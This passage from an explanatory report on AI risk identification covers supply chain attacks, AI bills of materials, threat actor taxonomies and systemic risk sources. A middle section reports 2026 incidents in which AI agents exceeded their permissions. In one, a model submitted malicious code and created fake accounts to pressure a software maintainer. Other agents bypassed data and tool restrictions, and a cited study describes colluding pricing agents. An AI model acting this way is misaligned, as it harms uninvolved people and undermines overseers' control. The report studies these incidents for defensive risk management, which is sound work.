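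PyPI recommends that developers use lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package. It also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious versions, since PyPI removed them within three hours. It would also delay an urgent security fix by three days, so PyPI advises combining it with a scan for known vulnerabilities.

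LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack, with isolated environments and stronger security checks. Attackers compromised it again in October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). They used three engineers' accounts on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, apparently with stolen access tokens. They started a release from one account and approved it from another, so approval by a second person gave no protection. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package with pinned versions, had escaped the March attack, but this time the attackers put the malicious version into Docker images as well.

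Other attacks in 2026 used different links in the supply chain. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, an index of JavaScript software, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the one that the AI developer Mistral provides for connecting to its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral attack explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service without that package. Two companies could therefore use the same model through Mistral's service but differ in their exposure, and a supplier list that recorded only "Mistral" would not show the difference.

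Attackers now also target add-ons for agents, called skills. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. A company that checked such a skill before installing it could have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code came later.

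### The G7's minimum elements

After the March attack, companies had to find out whether LiteLLM was anywhere in their systems. LiteLLM published scripts from users that searched a company's build logs for the two malicious versions. A company with an up-to-date software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product could have searched its SBOMs instead. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations, treats an SBOM as a nested list in which each component can have its own subcomponents.

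An SBOM for AI extends this record to models and data. CISA supported the idea in 2023, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries set it out in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and published a list of minimum elements on 12 May 2026. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the list as guidance on what organisations can reasonably expect from such a record.

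The list has 50 elements in seven clusters. The last column below shows what an entry for the dental assistant might contain.

| Cluster | Elements | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The assistant's supplier wrote this record on 3 November |
| System-level properties | 9 | Patients' questions go to a cloud server |
| Models | 13 | A dental model, fine-tuned from a named base model |
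| Dataset properties | 10 | Questions about teeth, labelled by contractors |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the assistant; link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | A filter against prompt injection |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Available 99% of the time |

The metadata describe the record itself, including who wrote it, with what tool, and at what stage of development. The author may not be the system's producer. A digital signature lets the dental practice check that nobody has altered the record since the author signed it. This cluster also covers how software components relate to each other, including whether one derives largely from another.

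The system-level cluster lists the product's parts and describes how data move between them. It would list the leaflet database and any outside services the assistant contacts, and state whether the supplier uses patients' questions to improve the model. It also has an element for the intended area of use, such as healthcare.

For models, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for names, versions, producers, licences, known limitations and training methods. The description should include any earlier models from which the model was derived, such as the base model that a company fine-tuned. A developer who learned of a backdoor in a base model could use these entries to find the models derived from it. The hash of the weights would help confirm that two companies have exactly the same model, though any fine-tuning would change the hash.

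The dataset cluster covers where the training and testing data came from, how they were collected and labelled, and whether they include personal or copyrighted material. One element covers statistical properties, such as averages and ranges. These might show that a hospital's records mostly concern older men, if the author chose to report patients' ages and sex.

The infrastructure cluster has only two elements: a list of software, which could run to hundreds of lines, and a link to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists. Its boundary with the system-level cluster isn't clear, because that cluster is supposed to include all software dependencies and frameworks in the system, while the examples under infrastructure include third-party libraries and frameworks. Different companies might list LiteLLM in different clusters, so anyone searching for it should check both.

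The security cluster records safeguards, certifications, the producer's published security contact details, and links to databases of known vulnerabilities. The performance indicators cover measures of security, such as resistance to manipulation, and operational measures, such as how long the supplier takes to resolve an incident. These last two clusters give a buyer some idea of how well the supplier looks after the system, which a list of components alone would not.

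The record covers much more than models and datasets, which account for 23 of the 50 elements. It would still miss some of the supply chain problems described above, because it has no separate element for who hosts a model, who owns the supplier, or how soon the supplier can withdraw the service. The working group considered an element for how much autonomy a system has, which would help people judge the damage from a compromise. It decided against a separate element, noting that different jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. A record could therefore look much the same for an assistant that only drafts emails and one that sends them without asking.

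### Blank fields and accurate entries

A supplier can record only what it knows. The company that sells the dental assistant may not know what data went into the base model, because the model's developer hasn't disclosed it. If the company uses the model through an online service instead of downloading it, it can't calculate a hash of the weights either. The fields for data and model identity would then be blank for the component that does most to determine what patients read.

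Public documentation often doesn't fill the gap. Sheh and Geappen write that most developers and vendors of foundation models (large general-purpose models like this base model) take a "trust us" approach and allow little or no tracing of their own supply chains. This is an expert judgement, and they give no figures for it. Many developers publish a model card, a short document about a model's performance and intended uses. Sheh and Geappen compare it to a food's nutrition label rather than its list of ingredients, although some cards do describe the training data. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two widely used formats for bills of materials, have added fields for training data and a model's origins, but developers may leave them empty.

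CISA says that when information is missing from an ordinary SBOM, the author should state whether it is unknown to them or they are withholding it. The dental practice would then know whether it could negotiate with its supplier for the information or whether asking again would be pointless. CISA adds that a recipient may treat a record as incomplete if the author withholds essential information about a component. Under the G7 list, authors should mark certain missing fields, such as a version number or hash, as unknown, but the list doesn't make the same general distinction.

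A complete and accurate record can still describe a dangerous system. Someone who made an SBOM just after installing the malicious LiteLLM release in March could have entered the correct name, version and hash. Those entries would not have revealed the theft until somebody published a warning about that version. A signature on the SBOM wouldn't help, because it only shows who wrote the record and that nobody has changed it since. CISA's minimum elements exclude methods for checking an SBOM's accuracy and completeness, though CISA suggests software analysis tools that can detect unlisted components.

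CISA asks for the list to include all components that make up the software, including indirect ones. Trivy, the scanner through which the March attackers probably got in, checked LiteLLM's code but wasn't part of the product that customers installed. A company's list could therefore be complete and still omit Trivy.

A list of components also doesn't show how they will behave together. The hospital's chatbot could have accurate entries for both its medical model and its general one, and the doctors still wouldn't know which was answering. Online services are harder to document because suppliers change them so often. CISA wants a new SBOM for every version or update, but acknowledges that this could overwhelm suppliers and customers.

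The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts much of this. It says an SBOM for AI isn't sufficient on its own and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security warnings. It also describes the elements as neither exhaustive nor mandatory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an ordinary SBOM in their technical documentation. Unless another law requires the extra information about models and data, the dental practice will mostly depend on what its supplier is willing to provide. A large hospital group could make the record a condition of the contract.

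## Threat actors and causes without an attacker

A record of components and suppliers describes what an organisation has to protect, but not from whom or from what. Strong passwords may stop a teenager with a downloaded hacking program but do nothing about a dishonest employee. Some harm, such as a flood in a data centre, involves no attacker.

### What naming the actor adds

A single entry in a developer's risk register, such as "theft of model weights", can cover threat actors who call for different defenses. A lone criminal has to get in from outside, perhaps through out-of-date software or a stolen password, so the developer can do a lot by updating software promptly and making logins more secure. A researcher on the developer's staff already has a valid login, but the developer can limit what that person could take by having staff use the model through an interface that runs it without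 letting anyone copy the weights. A foreign intelligence service might bribe the researcher, send its own candidate to a job interview, or tamper with equipment before delivery. Defending against that requires staff vetting, hardware checks and guarded buildings.

The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A developer defending only against criminals and its own staff could leave those eight until later.

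### ENISA's actors

ENISA's 2020 report on AI threats sorts attackers mainly by motive. The table separates insiders who intend harm from those who don't, as ENISA does in its text.

| Actor | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminals | Profit | Stealing card details through a chatbot |
| Insiders with intent | Theft or sabotage | Sabotaging a training dataset |
| Insiders without intent | None | Corrupting the dataset by accident |
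| States and groups they sponsor | Intelligence, or harm to another country | Searching for weaknesses in its AI systems |
| Terrorists | Physical damage or loss of life | Using a driverless car as a weapon |
| Hacktivists | Ideology or publicity | Hacking a system to show that it is possible |
| Unskilled attackers | Crime or ideology | Running an attack program that somebody else wrote |
| Competitors | Market share | Attacking a rival |

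Motives help an organisation decide which actors to worry about. Terrorists have little to gain from a dental practice, but criminals may want its patients' card details. Apart from motives, the list includes nothing for judging how likely an attack is, and ENISA warns that its order is not a ranking.

The dismissed receptionist doesn't quite fit ENISA's insider category, which includes employees and contractors with access to an organisation's networks. A practice manager might read "insiders" as meaning only current staff. The "avenger" in ANSSI's guide would be a better prompt because its example is a dismissed employee.

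The October 2026 version of MITRE ATT&CK lists 182 named attacker groups and 61 campaigns, separately from the techniques. A bank's security team can look up the groups known to attack banks and start with the techniques those groups use. This works only for attackers that somebody has detected and written about. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. ATT&CK will also never have an entry for an individual with few resources, such as a receptionist.

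### RAND's five classes of capability

RAND classifies attackers by their resources, regardless of motive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND, reprints the definitions.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
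| Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

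The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A skilled criminal group belongs among the professional opportunists when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, and among the syndicates when it spends months on one target. This distinction is useful because a defender who knows that a state is hostile still doesn't know how much it would spend on attacking a particular company.

Insiders fit this scale awkwardly. They usually have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but may already have access to the most sensitive files. RAND puts both in one class because robust protection against either requires a comparable investment, but acknowledges that the measures needed only partly overlap. A company could therefore spend enough to keep out a syndicate and assume it had covered the whole class, yet have done little to protect against its own staff. This would be a serious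 mistake, since RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Each feasibility score is a rough estimate for a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class. As with repeated prompt-injection attempts, more operations make a success more likely. Twenty independent operations with a 5% chance each would give a 64% chance of at least one success. A company therefore also needs to know how many attackers of each class are likely to try, which neither RAND's scale nor ENISA's list provides.

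Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the five classes to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a large transfer may be noticed, but an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation. For this asset, they added six methods to the 38, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and exploiting "risks from former employees". The experts rated former employees, exposed passwords and configuration errors as feasible routes even for amateurs. An outsider with almost no budget could therefore succeed because the defender forgot something, as the dental practice did.

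### Describing attackers by knowledge or access

Many attack taxonomies describe only what an attacker knows or can access, not who the attacker is. Vassilev and colleagues define a "white-box" attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and Intel's method records which assets an attacker can read or change. An engineer who trained a bank's fraud detector and a state that stole a copy of it are both white-box attackers and can calculate the same evasion attack.

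This is the right level of detail for someone testing the fraud detector, because the attack works equally well whoever carries it out, and the bank may never learn who did. A test based on one expected attacker could also miss an attack that someone else would try.

An attacker's knowledge and access can change, though, and how easily depends on who the attacker is. A black-box attacker with a large budget can become a white-box attacker by bribing an engineer. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general security guide from 2012, calls it "threat shifting" when adversaries change their plans to get around a safeguard. If the bank limits queries per customer, a bored amateur may give up, while a syndicate may open more accounts. The bank needs to describe attackers' access to work out which attacks are possible now, and the attackers themselves to judge whether a defence will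 last.

### Attacks on a system and misuse of one

An attack on an AI system targets the system or something in it, while misuse means using an AI system to harm someone else. A misused system may work exactly as its makers intended. The receptionist who altered the leaflet attacked the dental assistant. A fraudster who had an ordinary chatbot write convincing payment reminders and sent them to the practice's patients would be misusing the chatbot. The patients would lose money, but the chatbot, its data and its weights would be undamaged.

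The October 2026 version of ATT&CK added a campaign in which attackers used AI as one of their tools to breach Mexican government infrastructure. A government with no AI systems would still need to prepare for such a breach, but it wouldn't identify this risk from an inventory of its own AI assets.

Some cases involve both an attack on a model and misuse of it. A jailbreak is an attack on a model's restrictions, and the attacker may then use the model to plan a crime. Theft of weights can also lead to misuse, because the thief can run the model without any restrictions or monitoring. RAND's 2024 report covers weight theft but excludes misuse through legitimate interfaces from its scope.

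Published schemes often group attacks on AI systems with attacks that use them. ENISA's category of malicious use includes both. Huwyler's misuse category contains prompt injection and jailbreaking as well as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and disinformation. Of the 133 incidents from 2025 in that study, 81 fell into this category. The figure doesn't show whether companies most need to protect their own AI systems or to prepare for people who use other systems against them, because a hidden instruction in a company's documents and a fake video of its director would both count as misuse.

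The distinction affects who can act. The dental practice can protect its leaflets, but only the chatbot's provider can close the fraudster's account. The practice can do little about misuse of someone else's system beyond warning its patients and giving them a number to call.

### NIST's four kinds of threat source

Only one of the four kinds of threat source in NIST's guide involves an attacker.

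| Kind | NIST's description, shortened | Example at the dental practice |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit dependence on computers | The receptionist changes a dose |
| Accidental | Mistakes by individuals in the course of everyday work | A nurse uploads last year's leaflet |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software | The disk with the leaflets wears out |
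| Environmental | Disasters, and failures of infrastructure outside the organisation's control | A flood cuts off the telephone and internet lines |

The adversarial group includes some actors missing from ENISA's list, such as suppliers, partners and customers. The boundaries between the other groups depend partly on who controls what fails. For instance, a fault in the practice's own power supply is structural, while a failure of the public electricity network is environmental. NIST lists bombing under environmental sources, as a man-made disaster, even though it is deliberate.

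NIST also shows why an event's effects alone can't identify its source. A server may go offline because of an outside attack, sabotage by an administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. The outage looks the same to users in each case. An investigator working from a list of attacks would consider only two of these five causes.

Attack-centred lists therefore omit some ordinary causes of harm. Huwyler criticises ATLAS for largely leaving out failures without an adversary, such as unfair results and drift. Drift is a decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes after training. ENISA describes a slow form, often caused by sensors that gradually become less precise, and a sudden form, in which the meaning of an input or a label changes, for example because of new regulations. If a health authority lowered the maximum dose of a painkiller, a model trained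 on the old limit would give dangerous advice even though no one had altered it.

An organisation can look for drift by comparing the model's predictions with what later happened. It can also compare the statistics of current inputs with those of the training data, which may reveal a change before results get noticeably worse. ENISA notes that this allows retraining only when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule. Neither check defends against an attacker, so a company working from a list of attacks would have no particular reason to set one up.

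Drift isn't easy to place in NIST's scheme either. The closest category is structural, whose definition includes circumstances that exceed a system's expected operating parameters. But a manager reading "failures of equipment, environmental controls, or software" would probably think of a crash, and a drifting model keeps running. Huwyler's separate heading for drift is a better reminder to consider it. Huwyler filed few incidents under that heading and attributes this partly to companies not disclosing such failures.

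Sorting threats by cause may be unnecessary when the same defence works against all of them. A backup of the leaflets is useful after a fire, a mistake or sabotage, so a small practice might do better to ask what would happen if it lost each asset. NIST acknowledges that some taxonomies are organised by impact in this way. Cause becomes important when the defences differ. The receptionist could respond to a safeguard by looking for the backup and altering that too, which a flood can't do. NIST therefore rates adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, but rates the other three kinds only on their range of effects.

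### Unintended actions by AI systems in 2026

Each of NIST's four groups of threat sources consists of people, ordinary machines or outside events. In 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents had taken harmful or unauthorised actions that no attacker had directed.

The most serious of these reports came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. In July it ran cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how models instead took unauthorised actions against real people unconnected to the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute says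 it caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did then, and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute's first technical report, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, counted 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two exercises. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)*, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model was also involved. The totals differ because some are counts of runs and others are counts of actions.

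Researchers at the institute then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The replays can't establish exactly what happened in July, but they make a one-off fault look unlikely.

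Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a separate report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions on data, and bypassing limits on one of the model's own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

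Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the cases. After discovering the fourth, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because that search deliberately included many transcripts from work unrelated to cybersecurity.

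### Where existing schemes would record them

None of the schemes has an obvious place for these events. The table gives the nearest category in each.

| Scheme | Nearest category | Problem with the fit |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA's actors | Insiders without intent | A model is neither an employee nor a contractor |
| RAND's attacker classes | None | Both reports concern theft of weights or know-how |
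| NIST's threat sources | Structural, as a software failure | No rating for capability or choice of target |
| Vassilev and colleagues' attacks | None | Nobody attacked the model |
| Huwyler's categories | Unreliable outputs | The category covers wrong or unsafe content, not actions |

RAND and Vassilev and colleagues both state their scope, so these gaps aren't hidden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come close to the subject when they warn that a coding assistant with broad access might inadvertently show confidential material to staff who aren't authorized to see it. But they list this as one way secrets can leak, and the person who benefits is still human.

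NIST's scheme can record more of what happened if the analyst makes several entries. The configuration error behind the four earlier cases belongs under accidental sources, as a mistake by someone with special privileges. The July test is harder to classify. The institute deliberately chose to run it with internet access, so "accidental" would be the wrong label.

The AI Incident Database lists UK AISI as the deployer, the organisation using the system. This identifies who could have prevented the incident and avoids any judgement about what the model was. MIT's collection of risks, by contrast, lets an analyst name the AI itself as the cause.

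### A malfunction or an actor?

There are good reasons to classify the incidents as malfunctions. Developers can retrain a model, unlike a criminal gang, and testers can disconnect it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closest to this view. It attributes the incidents known by August to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. All three are problems for people to fix. Listing the model as a threat actor alongside criminals and spies could also make it easier for a company to blame the model for the company's own decisions.

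Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also focuses on the people running the tests. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he says the year's incidents at several organisations involved different failures, but in all of them nobody was monitoring the models. A taxonomy entry reading "rogue AI" would hide that lack of monitoring.

One argument for a separate actor category is that the model picked out a software maintainer and created fake accounts to pressure that person, whereas a structural failure, such as a worn-out disk, involves no choice of target. Another is that the usual remedies for structural failure, such as a spare server, would not have helped in July. The measures that help are closer to those for an untrustworthy employee: narrow permissions, monitoring, and a second person's approval for risky actions. UK AISI similarly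 concludes that a testing environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

This argument doesn't depend on whether a model has intentions. ENISA already counts employees who accidentally corrupt a dataset as threat actors, and RAND grouped insiders with syndicates because of the cost of defending against them, not because they share motives. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A tester who classified the July events as "unrealistic test conditions" would lose that evidence.

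The two views conflict only if each incident can have just one label. A developer needs the malfunction entry because it leads back to the training that produced the behaviour. An actor entry is probably more useful to an organisation that only uses agents, since it prompts someone to check what each agent can do. If the dental practice let its assistant book appointments and email patients, the manager could list the assistant among the staff who can use the email account, then decide whether it should be able to email every patient at once.

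## Risk sources that belong to no component

Some risk sources aren't in any component. Even if the dental practice lists every component, supplier and login, the manager cancels the old passwords, and each part passes its own tests, a patient could still be harmed because of how staff use the assistant, how several AI systems affect one another, or the pressures on the company that released it. Widespread use can also harm people who have never heard of the assistant.

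In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind trace the practice of checking parts separately to industries that handled hazardous materials in constrained settings. Engineers there assessed how each part could fail and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this method fails where people and software can interact very freely.

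### Use and overreliance

The international standard on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, gives an example of a working system used for the wrong task. A system built to identify faces in photographs on a social network can end up being used to identify criminal suspects in surveillance footage, which requires much greater precision. Scribd's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 AI Risk Management* reproduces the standard's wording.

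Suppose, for illustration, that a face recognition system wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. If it compares a stranger's face with a user's 200 friends, the chance of a wrong name is about 2%. If the police use it to compare a suspect's face with a million photographs, they should expect about 100 wrong matches. The weights, code and training data are identical in both cases, so a list of components would not show the difference in risk.

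*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) explains why assessing a model's use separately from the model matters more than it used to. Companies once trained a separate model for each problem, such as whether to approve a loan, so checking the model largely meant checking its use. A foundation model can do many jobs. An occasional false statement may matter little in a summary of a film review, but a lot in a summary of a legal contract.

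Overreliance can raise the risk even when the job stays the same. Suppose the dental assistant gets one answer in 200 wrong, and a nurse who reads every answer catches nine errors in ten. One wrong answer then reaches a patient for every 2,000 the assistant gives. After a few months of good answers the nurse stops reading them, and the rate rises tenfold to one in 200, although nobody has changed the assistant. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a slower effect, "capability erosion", in which people who rely on AI for a long time lose skills and come to depend on it more. The nurse might eventually be unable to spot a wrong dose even when reading carefully.

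### Interaction among AI systems

Two dental practices in the same town might each let an agent set the price of tooth whitening. If both agents learn to avoid undercutting each other, each practice sees healthy profits and has no reason to look for a fault, while patients pay more. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises an experimental study by Anthropic in which pricing agents colluded.

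Collusion is one of three kinds of failure in a taxonomy by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which *Guardrails Between Agents* also describes. The others are miscoordination among agents with the same goal and conflict among agents with different goals. Anthropic's study found both. In one task, agents could find the right answer only by pooling facts that each held alone, and accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85%, depending on the model. Agents with incompatible goals escalated to sabotage.

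The study also found that agents built on the same model make correlated choices. If a hundred practices use such agents and the model misreads a new rule on painkillers, all hundred may give the same wrong advice at once. Each practice could have judged its own risk correctly without knowing how many others would fail with it.

These problems are hard to find by testing agents one at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some of the risks are absent when an agent runs alone. They can also arise in ordinary settings. *Worse Together* (2026) gives the example of a shared food order to which several people's agents can add items. Five colleagues' agents might each sensibly order drinks for the whole office.

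In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described the evidence of such failures in deployed systems as limited. By October, *Worse Together* could cite an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face and another in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. These failures are hard to prevent because nobody controls all the agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that preventing them will take measures no single party can implement.

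### Organisational causes

The cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026 had an organisational cause as well as technical ones. Ciaran Martin concluded that nobody had been monitoring the models. People would not normally look for a test monitor in a list of components, and they are even more likely to overlook the lack of one.

Rushed releases are similar. Suppose the dental assistant's supplier has promised a new version in time for a trade fair, and the sales team's bonuses depend on meeting that deadline. Two days before the launch, a tester notices that the assistant gives wrong doses for children, but nobody is sure who can postpone the release. An engineer can correct the doses afterwards, but the next version will face the same deadline pressure and the same confusion about who can postpone it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives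 "ambiguous decision authority" as an example of a risk source that isn't inherently harmful but creates risk through the way an organisation works.

Such causes are difficult to measure, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests several signs to look for, including whether staff who assess risks are independent enough, whether anonymous surveys find that people are comfortable raising concerns, and whether anyone acts on internal reports. These signs are more useful for detecting a bad culture than for ruling one out, because a company could meet the first two and still release a model too early.

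### Effects on people who never use the system

If the dental assistant works very well, the practice may decide that it needs one receptionist instead of three. No repair to the system would prevent the harm to the two who lose their jobs, because the harm comes from the system's success, and a better model would probably make it worse.

Power can shift in the same way, without any individual practice choosing it. If most dental practices in a country used one supplier's assistant, that supplier would have considerable influence over what patients hear about their teeth, including which treatments are worth paying for.

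Environmental effects also come from many small decisions. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a blog post from the American standards body ANSI, repeats an estimate that by 2030 AI's growth could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 million more cars on US roads. The dental practice's share would be too small to list in its risk register. If every user leaves out its share for this reason, no register will include the total, so someone has to assess it for a whole industry or country.

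### Three layers of evaluation

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating generative AI in three layers, each adding more context. They used misinformation as an example.

| Layer | What evaluators examine | The misinformation example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its data and other technical parts | How often does the system produce false statements? |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Do users believe the statements, and does the product label them clearly? |
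| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Does public trust in shared media decline? |

A good result in one layer doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. A model that rarely makes mistakes could mislead more people than a less accurate one if users stop checking its output. Effects can also run in the opposite direction, since the opinions of the people who label training data can influence what a model later produces.

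The framework was an important step away from testing models in isolation, but two of the four groups above have no layer of their own. Collusion between pricing agents depends on more than either agent's capabilities and can happen without a user. A rushed release could cause problems in all three layers, and an evaluator would probably find those problems but not trace them to the deadline.

### The risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894

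ISO/IEC 23894 is a voluntary standard for organisations that develop or use AI, and its Annex B lists seven risk sources. Singapore Standards eShop's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) shows the 2023 edition as current.

| Risk source | Example at the dental practice |
|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | A patient describes symptoms that nobody included in the tests |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | The supplier can't explain why the assistant recommended a treatment |
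| Level of automation | The assistant passes an urgent case to a nurse who has no time to read it |
| Machine learning | The training data no longer resemble the practice's patients |
| System hardware | A slow network delays an answer |
| System life cycle | The practice keeps using a version that the supplier no longer maintains |
| Technology readiness | The supplier relies on a new technique whose faults nobody knows yet |

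Only the entries on machine learning and hardware are mainly about components. The others describe conditions, some of which can be harmful at both extremes. For instance, too little transparency makes a system hard to check, while too much can expose private information or trade secrets. New technology has unknown faults, but people may become complacent about mature technology.

The life cycle entry is the broadest. It includes the face recognition example, poor testing of new versions, and what happens when an organisation stops using a system. If the dental practice has relied on its assistant for years, switching it off may leave the staff without knowledge they once had. A manager working from a list of assets would be unlikely to think of this risk, because they are getting rid of the asset involved.

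The annex is weaker on the other groups. It covers inadequate testing but not a bonus that leads to it, and it has no entry for interactions among AI systems. The standard lists environmental impact as one of eleven objectives an organisation should consider, alongside fairness and safety, rather than as a risk source. Neither list includes employment or concentration of power. Some of these gaps reflect the standard's age. Ziosi and colleagues note that such standards mainly address narrow-purpose AI and largely predate general-purpose systems.

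### The sources of systemic risk in the EU Code

Providers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code was published on 10 July 2025 and will be reviewed at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). One chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most powerful capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this chapter, including an appendix that lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk.

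| Group | Sources | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what a model can do | 14 | Persuading people, planning far ahead, evading human oversight |
| Propensities: what it tends to do | 10 | Hallucinating, discriminating, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources: what its setting allows or encourages | 13 | Access to tools, the number of users, weak human oversight |

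The third group is the least like a list of assets. Two models with identical weights can pose very different risks if one answers questions for a hundred researchers and the other controls equipment at a power station. The appendix also covers interactions among AI systems better than ISO/IEC 23894 does, with entries for collusion, for conflict or miscoordination, and for interactions in general. It has no entry for commercial pressure or unclear authority, which the Code addresses in separate commitments on responsibilities and risk culture.

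Providers first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then consider each risk's nature and sources and decide whether it is systemic. Whatever they decide, they must also assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers therefore have to examine more than capabilities.

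Capabilities become more important again when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, the provider must define risk levels by the model's capabilities, and may add propensities or other measures. A provider could therefore list "very large number of users" as a risk source and still set a threshold that doesn't depend on it. Ziosi and colleagues find a similar imbalance in many companies' safety frameworks, which focus on capabilities and propensities and cover affordances and the setting in which people use a model less systematically.

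### What developers write down

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe with those that researchers list and those that have led to reported harm. It starts from the 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. Of these, 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, but most of those sections contained only the site's unfilled template. The 9,668 cards with real content in that section, about 2% of the total, contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks.

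Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into the seven categories of MIT's risk collection. They ran the sorting three times and kept a category if it came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks, the results agreed with human labels 84% of the time. For the researchers' risks, they used the categories that people had already assigned to 967 risks in an earlier version of MIT's collection. They also used GPT-4o to sort 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the same categories.

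Developers wrote mostly about the model. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of the incidents, while system failures and limitations made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Emphasis differed more in the other five categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
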